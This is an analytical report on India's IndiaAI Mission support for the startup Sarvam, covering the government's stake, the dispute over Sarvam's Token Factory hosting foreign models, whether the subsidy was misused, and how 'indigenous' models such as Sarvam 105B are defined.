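In June 2026 HCLTech bought 10.46 per cent of Sarvam for $150 million, as Sharma and Goel (2026) reported. PropNewsTime's *Sarvam secures fresh capital to deepen India's sovereign AI capabilities* gives the price as Rs 1,427.25 crore, which values the whole company at about Rs 13,600 crore. The table roughly estimates the stake the government would hold if it converted each possible amount of support at HCLTech's price.

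| Share of the computing bill | Amount (Rs crore) | Resulting stake |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 61.7 | 0.45% |
| 40% | 98.7 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 246.7 | 1.8% |

Only the full bill falls within the reported range. This is only weak evidence that the state paid for everything, because debentures of this kind often convert at a discount to the price new investors pay. At a 28 per cent discount, Rs 98.68 crore would also buy one per cent. And a summary on veda.ng, which traces back through the news site MediaNama to The Economic Times, links the debentures to the Rs 98.68 crore.

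If the conversion goes ahead as reported, the support will be more an investment than a gift. Taxpayers will own a small part of a company they helped at an early stage and share in whatever it earns, including from selling DeepSeek's output. A holding that small would ordinarily give the government little control over what Sarvam sells, but it will give the government a financial interest in the company whose conduct MeitY was asked about in November.

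### What Sarvam had to promise

The best public guide to the terms is the call for proposals, which Janmabhumi, a Malayalam newspaper, reprinted in English. Under the call, the developer keeps the intellectual property in its model, and the government gets a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes. IndiaAI releases its support in stages as the developer meets agreed milestones, and it can take shares later, on terms both sides accept.

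Applicants also had to supply a detailed budget, a timeline with deliverables and a plan for maintaining the model after its release. The panel's scoring criteria included applicants' technical record, use of Indian data, compliance with India's data protection law, financial viability and long-term sustainability. Applicants could raise venture capital at the same time.

Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who headed IndiaAI, told applicants that the selected model "will be monetised" and that the government would have full freedom to use it for the public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. He also said applicants could build on existing open-source models if they convinced the experts, but Sarvam says it trained its models from scratch.

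The call does not restrict what else a winner may sell, including foreign models. It does not require a company to keep its subsidised and private computing separate, and it has no provisions for audits or for recovering money from a company that changes direction. The milestones protect the state if a developer fails to deliver the promised model, but they do not apply to the developer's other business.

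Such rules could still exist, because the call requires every selected applicant to sign a formal funding or investment agreement, which one would expect to contain duties to report, rights of inspection and grounds for recovery. Until MeitY or Sarvam releases Sarvam's agreement, outsiders can't check Krishnan's finding of no misuse against its terms. Recipients were also unsure of parts of the deal in 2025. Abhishek Upperwal, the head of Soket AI Labs, told Inc42 that he had asked for Rs 14.5 crore in cash besides GPUs and had no proper sanction letter for the money, though he assumed he would get the GPUs.

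Users apply for subsidised chips through a website called the IndiaAI Compute Portal. They submit a project proposal, a draft bill based on the official price list, and a request for a subsidy. Takshashila Institution found that requests below 5,000 GPU-hours got automatic monthly approval and that a monitoring committee reviewed anything larger. Sarvam's 4,096 chips would use 5,000 GPU-hours in about 73 minutes, so a project of that size would have needed the committee's approval.

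The portal's list of awards also has columns for each project's length and start deadline. MeitY should therefore have a record of what it approved for Sarvam and for how long. It could compare that record with Yotta's usage logs, if it has the right to see them. That comparison would be much stronger evidence about the subsidised chips than a statement from the company.

### The pledge to release the models

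Sarvam promised to publish its weights after the award, under public pressure. In mid-2025 Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded startups could release their work openly while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised model stayed closed. Vivek Raghavan then told The Economic Times that Sarvam would release the models it was building under the Mission, with permissive licences. Singh confirmed that other government-sponsored models would also become public.

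Sarvam's pledge went beyond the rules as outsiders describe them. The call reserved a licence only for the government, and the Takshashila Institution found that the portal did not require users to share the resulting models or datasets. Sarvam fulfilled the pledge by releasing the 30B and 105B models in 2026.

The release of the models is probably the largest public return so far. A stake of one or two per cent may be worth Rs 100 to 300 crore on paper, at HCLTech's price, but the models are already available to every Indian company and university, and would remain so if Sarvam went bankrupt or lost interest in building its own. However, the release does not commit Sarvam to publishing later models, and Raghavan's pledge, as reported, covered only the models then under development.

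### The scheme also subsidises inference

Sarvam defends itself by distinguishing subsidised training from private inference, but the Mission does not limit its subsidies to training. Inc42 and Outlook Business reported in 2025 that inference and specialised applications qualified for the 40 per cent rate.

IndiaAI's official user guide, the *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, confirms that the portal's chips are also meant for inference. The guide, with prices from March 2026, matches types of GPU to typical jobs. The jobs suggested for eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, include running Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for a small number of simultaneous users. IndiaAI was therefore suggesting that users run a foreign model on its subsidised chips eight months before the dispute over Token Factory.

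The guide gives advice about hardware and does not establish that any company may resell foreign models at public expense. An applicant would still need approval for its project, and a committee might refuse to subsidise a commercial catalogue of Chinese models. But running a foreign model on subsidised chips isn't forbidden in itself, and using chips approved for training to do something else could be a breach even if the model were Indian. The online argument often treats these two issues as one.

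If Token Factory's chips are all private, as Sarvam says, the company passed up a subsidy for which it might have been eligible.

### Sarvam among the recipients

Sarvam received most of the Mission's early GPU subsidies. When Outlook Business reported the award, Sarvam's Rs 98.68 crore was 88 per cent of the roughly Rs 112 crore given by then. Its share fell as other model builders received awards, but model builders as a group have continued to receive nearly all of the subsidies.

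Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the portal, with data to 8 October 2026. Of Rs 1,275 crore in committed subsidies, Rs 1,058 crore, or 83 per cent, went to builders of foundation models through 16 approvals. Government departments and state-owned companies got 12.5 per cent. Researchers, students and fellows received Rs 10.14 crore, or 0.8 per cent, and some individual awards were for Rs 18. All other users, including startups that don't build foundation models, got less than four per cent.

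The total of Rs 1,275 crore is lower than the Rs 1,325.87 crore shown on the portal in May. Some awards may have shrunk or lapsed over the summer, or ThePrint may have counted differently. In February, the Takshashila Institution estimated that over 85 per cent of the subsidy went to model builders, which is close to ThePrint's estimate. Takshashila lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket, Gnani.ai, Gan.ai, Avataar AI and Zenteq among the recipients.

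Sarvam received about eight per cent of the October total if its subsidy was Rs 98.68 crore, or 19 per cent if the government paid the full cost. Either way, most of the money for model builders went to others.

A lopsided distribution is partly to be expected, because training a large model takes vastly more computing than a doctoral project. Sarvam's allocation also did not necessarily deprive anyone else of GPUs. In February 2026 the portal had around 40,000 GPUs, well over half of them idle, and just over 300 users. The Takshashila Institution blames the low use on slow approvals and strict eligibility rules, such as a minimum citation record for researchers. Simpler access to the idle GPUs would have helped a researcher with an Rs 18 award more than cutting Sarvam's subsidy.

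The government continues to support Sarvam with its planned model of about a trillion parameters, but does not seem to have announced how much computing the project will get, at what rate of subsidy, or whether Sarvam will issue more debentures for it. PIB's *India AI Stack* describes BharatGen, a university consortium led from IIT Bombay, as also working on models of up to trillions of parameters. By February 2025, a science ministry programme had separately sanctioned Rs 235 crore for BharatGen, almost as much as Sarvam's entire computing bill.

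## Was the support misused? The government's finding tested

Speaking for the government, Krishnan told reporters on Wednesday 25 November that "we do not see any misuse" of the Mission's support in the service Sarvam now offers. He based this on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience. Webindia123 carries his central remark in full.

The statement covers only Token Factory, not everything Sarvam has done with its award. One of its two grounds is the company's own account, and the other is vague. If Krishnan meant customers' experience of the service, that isn't evidence of which chips were used, because a bank that sends a question to Token Factory gets back text and can't tell whose GPU produced it.

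The wording became more definite as the news spread. Krishnan said the ministry did not see misuse. ANI's reporter wrote that the government "has found no misuse", which suggests that somebody had looked, and the headline stated that Sarvam did not misuse the support. About 40 minutes after Webindia123 posted the story, Amar Ujala was calling it a "clean chit". The reports of Krishnan's remarks mention no inquiry, audit or written order. There also seems to have been no answer in Parliament about Token Factory by early December. As the ministry's top civil servant, Krishnan was entitled to state its position, but "clean chit" makes that position sound like the result of an investigation.

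### What Sarvam says about its chips

The company's account comes mostly from Pratyush Kumar's post on X, which the press reported two days before Krishnan spoke. Kumar wrote that Sarvam used subsidised GPUs to train Sarvam 105B from scratch, and that the open-weight models in Token Factory run on GPUs that Sarvam has "privately procured, without any government support".

According to Rediff, Kumar also said that the government's money had gone to the cloud companies that supplied the GPUs and not directly to Sarvam. Sarvam still benefited just as much, as a tenant does when a rent subsidy is paid to the landlord. But if it never held the cash, it could not have spent it on something else, and could have misused the support only by running the wrong work on the GPUs.

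Kumar described the discount as 40 per cent, which favours the lower of the two accounts of what the state paid.

According to Amar Ujala's summary, Sarvam bought the chips with private investment, but Kumar's own word, "procured", could also mean rented. If Sarvam rents the chips, they could be in the same data centre as subsidised ones, and only the contracts and the system that assigns jobs to machines would separate them.

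A rough calculation suggests that Sarvam would not have needed subsidised chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported serving about 776 billion tokens a day on roughly 1,800 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which are similar to the H100. At that rate, the 450 billion tokens a day that Sarvam reports for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would take around 1,050 chips. Sarvam has access to some 2,000 Blackwells, which are newer and faster. If those are the privately procured chips, they could more than handle the reported traffic, though Sarvam also needs machines for its other models and for training.

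### Breach, diversion and defeat of purpose

People in this dispute have used "misuse" for at least three things.

A breach is a failure to keep the terms of the award. For example, Sarvam would be in breach if it missed an agreed milestone without permission or hid something its agreement required it to report.

Diversion means using the subsidised resource for a job the government did not approve. The clearest example would be running DeepSeek's model for paying customers on GPUs that the state was subsidising for training Sarvam 105B. Diversion would almost certainly also be a breach, but a company could commit many other breaches without it.

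Defeat of purpose is the loosest of the three. A company can follow its agreement in full, including the terms on chip use, and still set back the programme's aim. Sarvam would come close to this if it delivered the promised model, then stopped building its own models and relied on reselling other companies' models.

Krishnan's remarks, together with Kumar's, make up an argument with three premises:

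1. The government gave its support for building indigenous models.
2. Sarvam has delivered one such model and is building another.
3. The commercial service uses other resources.

The conclusion is that Sarvam did not misuse the support. Krishnan himself supplied the first two premises. The third relies on ANI's report that he treated the commercial service as a parallel track, and its detail about chips comes from Kumar.

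If all three premises are true, they rule out diversion. They don't quite rule out a breach, because the agreement could contain duties that the premises don't cover. They also don't rule out that the support's purpose was defeated, unless that purpose was simply to get a model built.

### What was the support for?

Official documents support Krishnan's description. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* invites proposals for "state-of-the-art foundational AI models trained on Indian datasets" and says the initiative aims to establish indigenous models. The government clearly funded Sarvam to build a model, not to run a marketplace, though whether Sarvam 105B counts as indigenous is a separate question.

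IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment of the scheme, says that it can also pay for ancillary expenses such as data and personnel. If Sarvam received money for staff, separate GPUs would not rule out a breach, because engineers paid from the award might have worked on Token Factory. The reported award leaves almost no room for salaries, so this is probably not a problem for the first model. It could be one for the trillion-parameter model, whose terms are not public.

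The premise matters most in judging whether the subsidised chips were diverted, because it establishes what they were for. The Mission subsidises inference for some users, but approval to train a model would not automatically cover using the same machines to serve customers.

Some official descriptions of the aim are much broader than others. The call for proposals also mentions strengthening India's position in the global AI ecosystem. domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM* lists needs the models should meet in healthcare, education, agriculture, climate change and governance. In February PIB tied Sarvam's selection to technological sovereignty, self-reliance and "strategic autonomy". Choudhury and Tripathi's *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally* quotes Krishnan as calling the Mission a "catalyst" meant to focus attention on what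 needs to happen in AI, and as saying it has succeeded in that sense.

A company can hardly defeat the aim of focusing attention, and it can meet the aim of getting a model built by building one. But Sarvam could deliver a model and then undermine the aim of self-reliance by making India more dependent on foreign models. Krishnan's answer in November rests on the model-building aim. The government had advertised self-reliance when it was taking credit for Sarvam, and the backlash described in Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) also concerned that aim.

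### What did Sarvam deliver?

Sarvam delivered its 30B and 105B models. According to *IndiaAI Mission*, the IT minister named them in Parliament in July among the notable models under the programme. So the ministry was treating them as the product of its support four months before anyone asked about Token Factory.

Sarvam's models are not exactly what the government announced. When it selected Sarvam in April 2025, the plan was for an open-source model with 120 billion parameters and public-service uses called "2047: Citizen Connect" and "AI4Pragati", according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. The released model is an eighth smaller. This is weak evidence of a breach, because parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, developers often change a design after early experiments, and MeitY may well have agreed to the change. The public-service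 uses matter more to what citizens were supposed to get, and Krishnan's reported remarks do not mention them.

MeitY should be able to settle this easily. The government pays by milestone (NeGD, 2025), so someone in the ministry must have decided whether 105 billion parameters met the target before releasing the last instalment.

Sarvam's delivery of the models is also some evidence that it didn't divert the computing, since it must have used a good part of its allocation to train them. But this doesn't account for the whole allocation. Sarvam was awarded about 17.9 million GPU-hours, more than six times the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024.

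There are innocent explanations for most of the gap. DeepSeek left its research and trial runs out of the figure, and such runs often use more computing than the final one. DeepSeek's engineers are also unusually good at saving computing time, while Sarvam was training two models and learning as it went. Sarvam may also not have used its full allocation. But finding out what each of the 4,096 chips was doing for six months would require checking the logs, because a finished model doesn't show how they were used.

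As for purpose, Sarvam has not stopped building models. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company planned to build a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and price it at a fifth of what global rivals charge. Sarvam also announced an India-hosted inference platform at the same time. It therefore presented hosting and model-building as parts of one plan well before the backlash, which makes it hard to argue that it took the subsidy and changed its mind. However, Sarvam has yet to deliver the larger model, and the complaint about purpose will be much stronger if that model never appears or is a lightly altered version of someone else's.

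### Whose resources does the service use?

The case against diversion rests almost entirely on Kumar's statement that Token Factory runs on private GPUs. This is more believable because the six-month rental of subsidised H100s had very probably ended long before Token Factory opened in November.

But Krishnan also said that the government is "continuing to support" Sarvam on the trillion-parameter model. If that support includes GPUs, Sarvam may be running subsidised and private machines at the same time. When a training job crashes or finishes early, hundreds of subsidised chips can sit idle while customers wait for answers, and there is an obvious temptation to use those chips to serve them. Nobody has produced evidence that Sarvam has done this, but an inspector should check. Kumar's point that subsidised GPUs trained Sarvam 105B doesn't settle the question, because it is about an earlier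 project.

The premise that the service uses other resources is false if taken literally, since Token Factory sells Sarvam 105B, whose weights exist because of the subsidy. Kumar's claim is only about GPUs. Selling the subsidised model does not affect the charge of misuse, because the ministry expected from the start that the developer would earn money from it, as Outlook Business reported. Nobody would have objected to a service that sold only Sarvam 105B.

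If misuse means breaking the terms of the support, Sarvam may not have needed to show that it used private chips. The published call doesn't require a winner to keep its businesses separate, though the signed agreement might. Using private chips also proves very little about whether Sarvam worked against the purpose of the support, because if selling Chinese models undermines Indian ones, it does so whichever chips they run on.

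The concern is that customers who come to Sarvam for an Indian model will see DeepSeek listed beside it and choose that instead. Sarvam's prices suggest otherwise, since it now charges less for its own model than for DeepSeek's. Usage figures for each model would be better evidence. Sarvam has advertised the traffic on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a matching figure for Sarvam 105B would do much to show whether the catalogue brings customers to the Indian model or draws them away.

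Eight days before Token Factory opened, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to put indigenous models first and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems. This would not forbid an ordinary business from using Kimi. But it suggests that officials want Indian models to be used as well as built, and Krishnan's argument addresses only building them.

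### Is a private GPU really private if the state paid for another one?

If the state pays part of a company's training bill, the company has that much more of its own money for everything else, possibly including GPUs for DeepSeek. Private investment could then cover every Token Factory invoice, and Kumar's statement could be entirely true, even if the subsidy had helped to build the service.

Whether this happened depends on what Sarvam would have done without the award. The training bill was reportedly Rs 246.7 crore, of which the state paid 40 per cent (Rs 98.7 crore) and Sarvam paid Rs 148 crore.

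The first possibility is that Sarvam would have trained the same model anyway, at the same price. Without the award, it would have spent Rs 246.7 crore of its own money. With the award, it spent Rs 148 crore, which left Rs 98.7 crore for other things. That would rent about 560 H100s for a year at Rs 200 an hour, roughly the world market rate. In this case, the public in effect paid for a hosting business, and the model would have been built without public money.

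Now suppose that Sarvam would not have trained a large model without help. In that case, the award led it to spend Rs 148 crore of its own money on training, leaving less for hosting than it would have had without the award. The table shows the change in Sarvam's free cash in each case, in crores of rupees, and includes the possibility that the state paid the whole bill.

| Without the award, Sarvam would have | State paid 40% | State paid 100% |
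|---|---:|---:|
| trained the same model anyway | +98.7 | +246.7 |
| trained no large model | −148.0 | 0 |

Sarvam might instead have trained something smaller without the award, which would fall between these cases. At the 40 per cent rate, the award freed money for other uses only if Sarvam would otherwise have spent more than Rs 148 crore on training.

That seems unlikely for 2025. Business Today's *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (2025) put the company's funding in May of that year at $53 million, somewhat more than the $40 million that later totals imply. The full training bill would have used between half and two thirds of all the money Sarvam had raised. Until then, it had released a model of two billion parameters and Sarvam-M, which was adapted from a French model and which critics called unoriginal. A company in that position would more likely have kept adapting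 other people's models than spent most of its money training its own. If so, and if the state paid only 40 per cent, the objection fails for the first award.

The argument has more force for the support Sarvam is getting now. By August 2026 the company had raised close to $349 million and had publicly promised to build a trillion-parameter model. With that much money and that commitment, it might well build the model without a subsidy, in which case each rupee of support frees a rupee for something else. But Sarvam may have made the promise because it was counting on government support. MeitY should be able to find out, since it can ask what the company would do without the money.

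Token Factory may also have benefited indirectly from public money. The award helped Sarvam build its models, the models helped make the company famous, and investors then put in the money that presumably paid for many of the private chips. But governments subsidise young companies partly in the hope that private investors will follow. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* quotes the call as allowing the support "in addition to the funds raised by the entity". The state also took a claim on Sarvam's shares so that it would gain if the company did well.

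The fact that money is interchangeable is in any case a poor reason to accuse Sarvam of misuse. If the company would have trained the model anyway, the government wasted its subsidy, and the fault lies with whoever approved it. The terms of the call made this more likely. According to Janmabhumi, companies already working on models could apply, and funding was available at an early, middle or late stage. Companies at a late stage are the most likely to finish without help.

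### The government as judge of its own choice

Krishnan's ministry was not a neutral judge. Free Press Journal reported that the state expected to own one to two per cent of Sarvam through convertible debentures, though it is unclear whether they have been converted. In October the armed forces also signed an agreement to work with Sarvam on AI applications, research, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). The military headquarters involved described the aim as "secure, sovereign and scalable" AI.

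The shares are the weaker part of this objection. Suppose Sarvam diverted subsidised computing worth Rs 100 and turned all of it into extra value for its shareholders. A government with a two per cent stake would get Rs 2 back and lose Rs 98, so it has a strong financial reason to catch diversion. An official might worry more that a scandal would make the stake's value collapse, but even the whole stake is small compared with the Mission's budget.

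The bigger problem is that MeitY's own reputation was at stake. It picked Sarvam, its minister named the models in Parliament, and the government's press office held the company up as an example. If Sarvam had misused the support, people would have asked why MeitY hadn't noticed. That gave officials an incentive to accept a reassuring answer from the company.

Krishnan may still be right. Every ministry that gives grants has to supervise the recipients it chose, and MeitY probably knows far more about Sarvam's award than any outsider. But because of this conflict of interest, his word should carry less weight than an independent check. The Comptroller and Auditor General, the constitutional officer who audits the Indian government's spending, is an obvious candidate to carry one out.

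Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan would caution against taking such checks too far. They argue that AI companies need freedom to change direction when their first assumptions prove wrong, and that distrust between the state and business discourages long-term investment. A rule that recipients may sell only Indian models might threaten that freedom, but an audit of what each machine was used for would hardly do so.

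### Revenue and the other startups

Krishnan also argued that AI companies "require a revenue model" and that several other startups had come to MeitY with comparable offerings.

The point about revenue is true, but it bears only on whether the support served its purpose, not on whether Sarvam broke its agreement. If the aim is to have Indian companies that keep building models, they have to survive between one model and the next. Sarvam's revenue of Rs 45.1 crore in the 2026 financial year would have covered less than a fifth of its first training bill. The ministry considered this from the start, since it told the panel to score applicants on financial viability.

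The argument lacks a reason why the revenue has to come from Chinese models. Sarvam could instead sell its own model, voice tools and services to government and business, as it already does. The reason is probably that a host without Chinese models would lose business. If so, the government is relying on foreign models to pay for Indian ones, which it might have said more openly.

The other startups' proposals suggest that Token Factory is a normal kind of business and that the ministry had met the idea elsewhere, but they do not show that the ministry had approved it for companies with subsidised GPUs. ANI's report does not say whether the startups had received support, or whether their services include Chinese models. If several of them are waiting for a signal, Krishnan's answer may have been meant for them as well. By defending Token Factory rather than calling it misuse, he has in effect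 told them all that they can go ahead.

### Records that would settle the question

Most of the remaining questions depend on records. The table lists those that would test whether public and private resources were kept separate, and the organisations most likely to hold them.

| Record | Likely holder | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices or leases for Token Factory's GPUs | Sarvam and its suppliers | Who paid for which machines, and when |
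| Usage logs for the subsidised GPUs | Yotta, and any supplier for the new model | Whether unapproved work ran on them |
| Token Factory's serving logs | Sarvam | Which machines answered customers |
| Signed agreement and any amendments | MeitY and Sarvam | What Sarvam had to do, report or avoid |
| Milestone reports and payment approvals | IndiaAI | What was due, what officials accepted and what they paid |
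| Staff and data costs charged to the award | Sarvam and IndiaAI | Whether public money paid for work on the service |

Invoices would prove that Sarvam has private GPUs, which few people doubt, but not that it uses only those for customers. To establish that, an auditor would need to match the serial numbers on the invoices with the machines in the serving logs and check that none of the subsidised machines appear there.

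Logs from the subsidised GPUs would be a good cross-check, at least where another company owns the chips, because Sarvam does not write them. Training and serving also look different from outside. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step for days or weeks and send little data out. A customer service handles a stream of small requests that rises in the morning and falls at night. An auditor would therefore have a fair chance of noticing if a training cluster had started serving customers, even without being able to read the contents of any job.

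Sarvam might reasonably object to publishing its chip prices and customer traffic. An auditor could instead inspect the two sets of records in private and publish a page stating which machines they covered, for which dates, and whether they overlapped.

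## What counts as an indigenous model

In defending Sarvam, Krishnan assumes that Sarvam 105B is an indigenous model. The government uses the term for models developed in India, but it does not seem to have published a test for how much of the work must be Indian. "Developed" could cover anything from inventing a design to spending a few weeks adjusting a foreign model.

### Degrees of local origin

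Besides its weights, a language model has an architecture, the design that sets how many layers of arithmetic it has and how they connect. A developer can make or borrow either one, so a model can be local to different degrees. The table is ordered from most local to least.

| Degree | What the developer makes | Skill the country gains | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own design and data, trained from scratch | Design, data and weights | Research, data work and large training runs | Usually the chips and much of the software |
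| Published design, trained from scratch | Data and weights | Data work and large training runs | The design as well |
| Training on another model's outputs | New weights | Training runs, with less data work | Much of the knowledge, including the other model's mistakes |
| Further training of foreign weights | Changes to the weights | Adapting and testing models | Most of what the model knows |
| Hosting foreign weights unchanged | Nothing in the model | Running models cheaply for many users | The whole model |

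"From scratch" means that a model's weights start as random numbers. The developer can still train the model on text that a stronger model wrote, which engineers call distillation. That text might be a few thousand sample answers or most of the training data, so it is often hard to say where distillation begins.

The degrees of indigenous development matter more when a company needs a new model than when it runs an existing one. A company that holds a copy of the weights under a permissive licence can run the model without asking anyone, whoever trained it. But if DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, a company that only hosts models would be left with an ageing one. A company that can do further training could keep the old model useful for a while, and one that can train from scratch could replace it. Also, only the original developer knows what text the model was trained on.

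### What the IndiaAI Mission asked for

The IndiaAI Mission's requirements were looser than many of Sarvam's critics assume. It called for proposals for foundational models trained on Indian datasets, but was willing to let applicants start from existing open-source models. In February 2026 PIB wrote that such models "must be trained on Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts". A foreign model could meet this data requirement with enough further training on Indian text.

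In July 2026, the IT minister told Parliament that the government had identified 20 "indigenous sovereign" model proposals. According to *IndiaAI Mission*, 12 were for large language models and eight for small ones. His reported answer doesn't include a definition of "indigenous."

Training from scratch on a published design therefore exceeds what the published terms required, though Sarvam's signed agreement may have required it. Hosting DeepSeek's weights unchanged would not qualify under any of these descriptions, and Sarvam doesn't claim it would.

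Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Business Today that the company tracks how much of the knowledge needed to build a globally competitive language model it has developed in-house, and tries to maximise that fraction. This is a sensible measure of skill, although nobody outside the company can calculate it. India's gain also looks fragile by this measure. Kumar said that 30 to 40 people worked on the models and that about 15 formed the core group building the language models, so a foreign laboratory could quickly hire away the people who hold much of that knowledge.

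### Sarvam-M, the adapted French model

Sarvam-M is a clear case of further training. Sarvam started with the weights of Mistral Small 3.1, which carry the Apache 2.0 licence. It trained them on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. NVIDIA's *sarvam-m* names the exact Mistral file and lists the architecture as Mistral-Small.

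Sarvam never hid that Sarvam-M was built on a Mistral model. When it released Sarvam-M on 23 May 2025, it reported an average improvement of 20 per cent over Mistral's original on Indian-language tests, and similar gains in mathematics and programming. Sarvam-M might have met the Mission's data rule.

The public reaction was harsher. Deedy Das, an investor at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that Sarvam's flagship, Sarvam-M, was a further-trained Mistral model with 23 downloads two days after release. He called it embarrassing and compared it with a speech model by two Korean students that had drawn about 200,000 downloads in a month. Download counts are a poor measure of a model's quality, especially after two days. But the objection to the model's origin persisted, partly because the government had chosen Sarvam a month earlier to build India's own model. Sarvam-M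 was not the model promised under that award.

Sarvam had already trained a small model from scratch, the two-billion-parameter Sarvam-1, released in October 2024. Building Sarvam-M gave the company practice with training on example answers and reinforcement learning, both of which it also used for its 2026 models.

### Sarvam 30B and 105B

Sarvam says it trained its two 2026 models from scratch. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

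| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Active for each token | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Layers | 19 | 32 |
| Experts per layer, and number chosen | 128, choosing 6 | 128, choosing 8 |
| Training text, in tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Longest input, in tokens | 65,000 | 128,000 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

The totals and input lengths come from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The details of the layers and routing come from NVIDIA, and the rest come from Sarvam.

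Anyone can check that these numbers are consistent. Sarvam AI's model card, *sarvam-105b-fp8*, lists a width of 4,096 for the larger model and 2,048 for each expert. A standard expert contains three 4,096 by 2,048 grids of numbers, or about 25 million parameters. The model has 129 experts in each of 31 layers, including one shared expert that every token uses, and none in the remaining layer, so the experts total 101 billion parameters. Attention, which relates each word to the others, and the vocabulary account for the last few billion.

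The descriptions of its languages are less consistent. The current documentation, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, lists the ten most-spoken Indian languages and English, while the model card advertises performance across 22. Both can be true, because a model can learn something of a language from little training data. According to the company's technical account, the ten received a substantial part of the training budget, so customers can expect the model to be more reliable in Marathi than in Santali.

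Sarvam also had far more computing power than it needed to train the two models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Sarvam 105B, that is 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the same rule, and DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million GPU-hours for that training. At the same efficiency, Sarvam 105B would have taken some 600,000 GPU-hours and the 30B model another 190,000.

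The reported award was large enough to cover both runs. They would account for under five per cent of its GPU-hours, or under 15 per cent if Sarvam needed three times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek for the same work.

### A borrowed design

Soon after the February 2026 summit, critics on X read the larger model's configuration file and called the model a "scaled-down DeepSeek architecture", according to *Why calling Sarvam a DeepSeek clone*, which defends the company. The critics were partly right about the design, because Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention, a method DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to compress the information a model must store about a long text. NVIDIA, which worked with Sarvam on the models, describes this part as similar to DeepSeek-V3.

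AI developers commonly borrow each other's designs. DeepSeek published its method so that others could use it, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture very close to DeepSeek-V3's. Few people call Kimi a fake or a copy for that reason. A developer who borrows a design still has to collect trillions of tokens of text and keep thousands of chips running for weeks to train the model.

Copying weights would be much more serious, but the published dimensions make a simple copy very unlikely. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 256 experts per layer, so its weights don't fit into Sarvam's model. Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air is a closer match, with the same width, the same number of experts and almost the same total size, but it has 46 layers, narrower experts and a different kind of attention. Someone could cut and reshape a foreign model to fit, but that would take real work and probably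 leave traces in the weights, and nobody seems to have found any.

The model card's instructions for running Sarvam 105B include switching on two small programs written for GLM-4.5, which separate the model's reasoning from its answer and pick out its requests to use tools. Sarvam's model evidently writes its reasoning and tool requests in GLM's format. The most likely reason is convenience, since the programs already existed. Training on GLM's outputs could also explain the shared format, but the format is very weak evidence of such training.

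Outsiders can't check whether Sarvam used other models' outputs, and this is the main gap in the public evidence. In its technical account, Sarvam says it invested heavily in "synthetic data", which is model-written training text, across every category. It also says that the example answers used after the main training were "produced internally". It doesn't name the models that produced either. If Sarvam generated all of this text with its own earlier models, Kumar's "no data dependency" is right. If it ran a downloaded Chinese or American model on its own machines, the answers would still be "produced internally", but some of 105B's knowledge would come from that model.

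NVIDIA says Sarvam pretrained the models from scratch using NVIDIA software. It was in a position to know, but it also supplies Sarvam's chips and has since invested in the company. Artificial Analysis also says the models were trained from scratch, but it tested only the finished models. The claim is probably true, and Sarvam could provide much stronger evidence by sharing training logs and some weights saved early in training.

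### How South Korea drew the line

South Korea has also had to decide what counts as an indigenous model when awarding public funding. In August 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model, with state support in GPUs and data. The teams came from Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The ministry planned to drop teams at intervals until two were left.

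Teams had to do everything from design to the main training themselves, and could not fine-tune a foreign model. They could use open-source technology, but the ministry later explained that, at a minimum, a developer had to start from reset weights and train them itself.

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its 100-billion-parameter model from GLM-4.5-Air. Ko had compared some of the scaling numbers inside the two models and found that their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was close to 1. This was a bad test because these numbers are nearly all positive and close to a common average, so even unrelated models can score high. For two unrelated lists with the same average *m* and spread *s*, the cosine similarity is about *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²). If the spread is a tenth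 of the average, that is 0.99.

Upstage answered the next day by showing its training logs and intermediate copies of the model to an audience in Seoul. Logs are good evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch, because a model with random weights starts with predictions no better than chance. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, its prediction error starts at about 12, the natural logarithm of 200,000. A model with trained weights would start far lower, at perhaps two. Ko apologised for making the accusation without enough checking.

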